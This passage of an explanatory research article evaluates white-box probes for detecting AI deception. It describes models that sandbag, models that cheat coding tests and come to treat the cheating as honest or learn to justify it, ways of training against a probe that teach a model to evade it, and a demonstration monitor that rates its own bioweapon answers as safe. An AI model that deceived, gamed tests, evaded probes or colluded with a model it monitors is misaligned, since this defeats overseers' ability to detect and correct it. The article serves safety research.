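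They then trained a probe to tell the underperforming model from a harmless twin that had also been fine-tuned. It worked perfectly on that pair. On pairs from three new training runs, it scored 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In two of the three runs, it usually rated the harmless model as more suspicious.

Using more training runs didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained a probe on four of the five pairs and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each pair. They had set a passing standard beforehand: a score of at least 0.9, with at most 10% false positives, in four of the five tests. The probe reached those thresholds in only one test, or two when they added more kinds of harmless fine-tuning. One of the five runs had failed to produce a model that underperformed, so a failure there would be weak evidence against the probe, but the probe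 also fell short on at least two of the other four.

Soopal and colleagues adapted their attack only to the text monitor, so their results don't measure how well the probes would withstand an adversary. The results do show that a probe can separate two models almost perfectly and still have learned the wrong invariant, much as an image detector once learned the blank borders of handwritten digits.

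### Training a model against a lie detector

Developers might also penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects a lie, hoping to make it honest. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, tested this on programming tasks where a model could cheat by writing the expected test results into its code. FAR.AI's newsletter *The Deception Problem* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat also came to treat the cheating as honest. When the researchers penalised models for triggering the probe, the models could learn to write convincing justifications for cheating. But when the penalty was high and the researchers limited how far the model could move from an honest original, the model stayed honest.

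A model that has come to regard cheating as honest can cheat without violating the invariant, because its statement that the solution is honest matches the probe's reading. The check compares the model's statement with its beliefs, and training can change those beliefs. Limiting how far the model moves from the original probably helps because it protects the beliefs as well as the signal the probe reads.

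Developers are much more likely to teach the model to evade the probe if they apply the penalty by putting the probe's score directly into the training loss, which provides exact gradients, than if they use ordinary reinforcement learning, where the score is only part of the reward for a finished answer.

### The case for white-box lie detection

FAR.AI's deception team believes that during typical reinforcement learning, probes will be harder for a model to evade than monitors that read its text. Its reasons are that models rely on their existing internal representations, so suppressing them tends to reduce ability, and that training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs.

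The lower quality of the database queries somewhat supports the claim about ability. Whether the claim about pressure holds depends on what developers do. If they keep retraining until the probe stops raising alarms, or release whichever version triggers the fewest, they are selecting for models that pass the probe, even if its score never enters the training loss.

The team also points out that a language model used as a monitor might collude with the model it monitors, while a simple probe can't because it has no goals. To demonstrate the risk, the team built a language model monitor that judged answers accurately, except that it always rated its own answers about developing biological weapons as safe. Text monitors also have little evidence to work with when a model has a secret goal and consistently denies it.

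The team says that supporters of white-box methods still need to show that these methods work at least as well as text monitors in typical cases and are more robust under adversarial pressure. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since provided good evidence on typical cases, but their main experiments didn't include an adversary that knew about the probe.

Their results on hidden goals are also less one-sided than the 99.5% figure suggests. They kept only lies that a separate monitor had recognised from the model's written reasoning, which probably left out some of the harder cases. They also tested a much simpler method, which asks the model whether it told the truth and measures how likely it is to answer "Yes" or "No". Across eight models with hidden goals, this method had a median score of 91.3%, and the probe had 90.8%. Much of the information was therefore available from the model's output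 probabilities, which training can change more directly.

Researchers also need test cases where they know what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that they don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. One of the eight models had learned to hide its maths ability and deny having it, and the probe ranked only 63% of its denials correctly. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, this rose to 93%. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example, and they found some support for this using other tools that read activations. They may be right, but if researchers can explain every miss by saying the model didn't believe it was lying, no test can show the probe is wrong. They need another way to establish what the model believes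 before they run the probe.

A more direct test of the premise would have attackers who know the probe suppress the signal while keeping the model as good at the harmful task as they can. Researchers would measure how well the model still does the task over several training runs, with harmless fine-tuned models for comparison. If performance fell sharply however the attackers suppressed the signal, the harmful behavior would probably depend on that signal.
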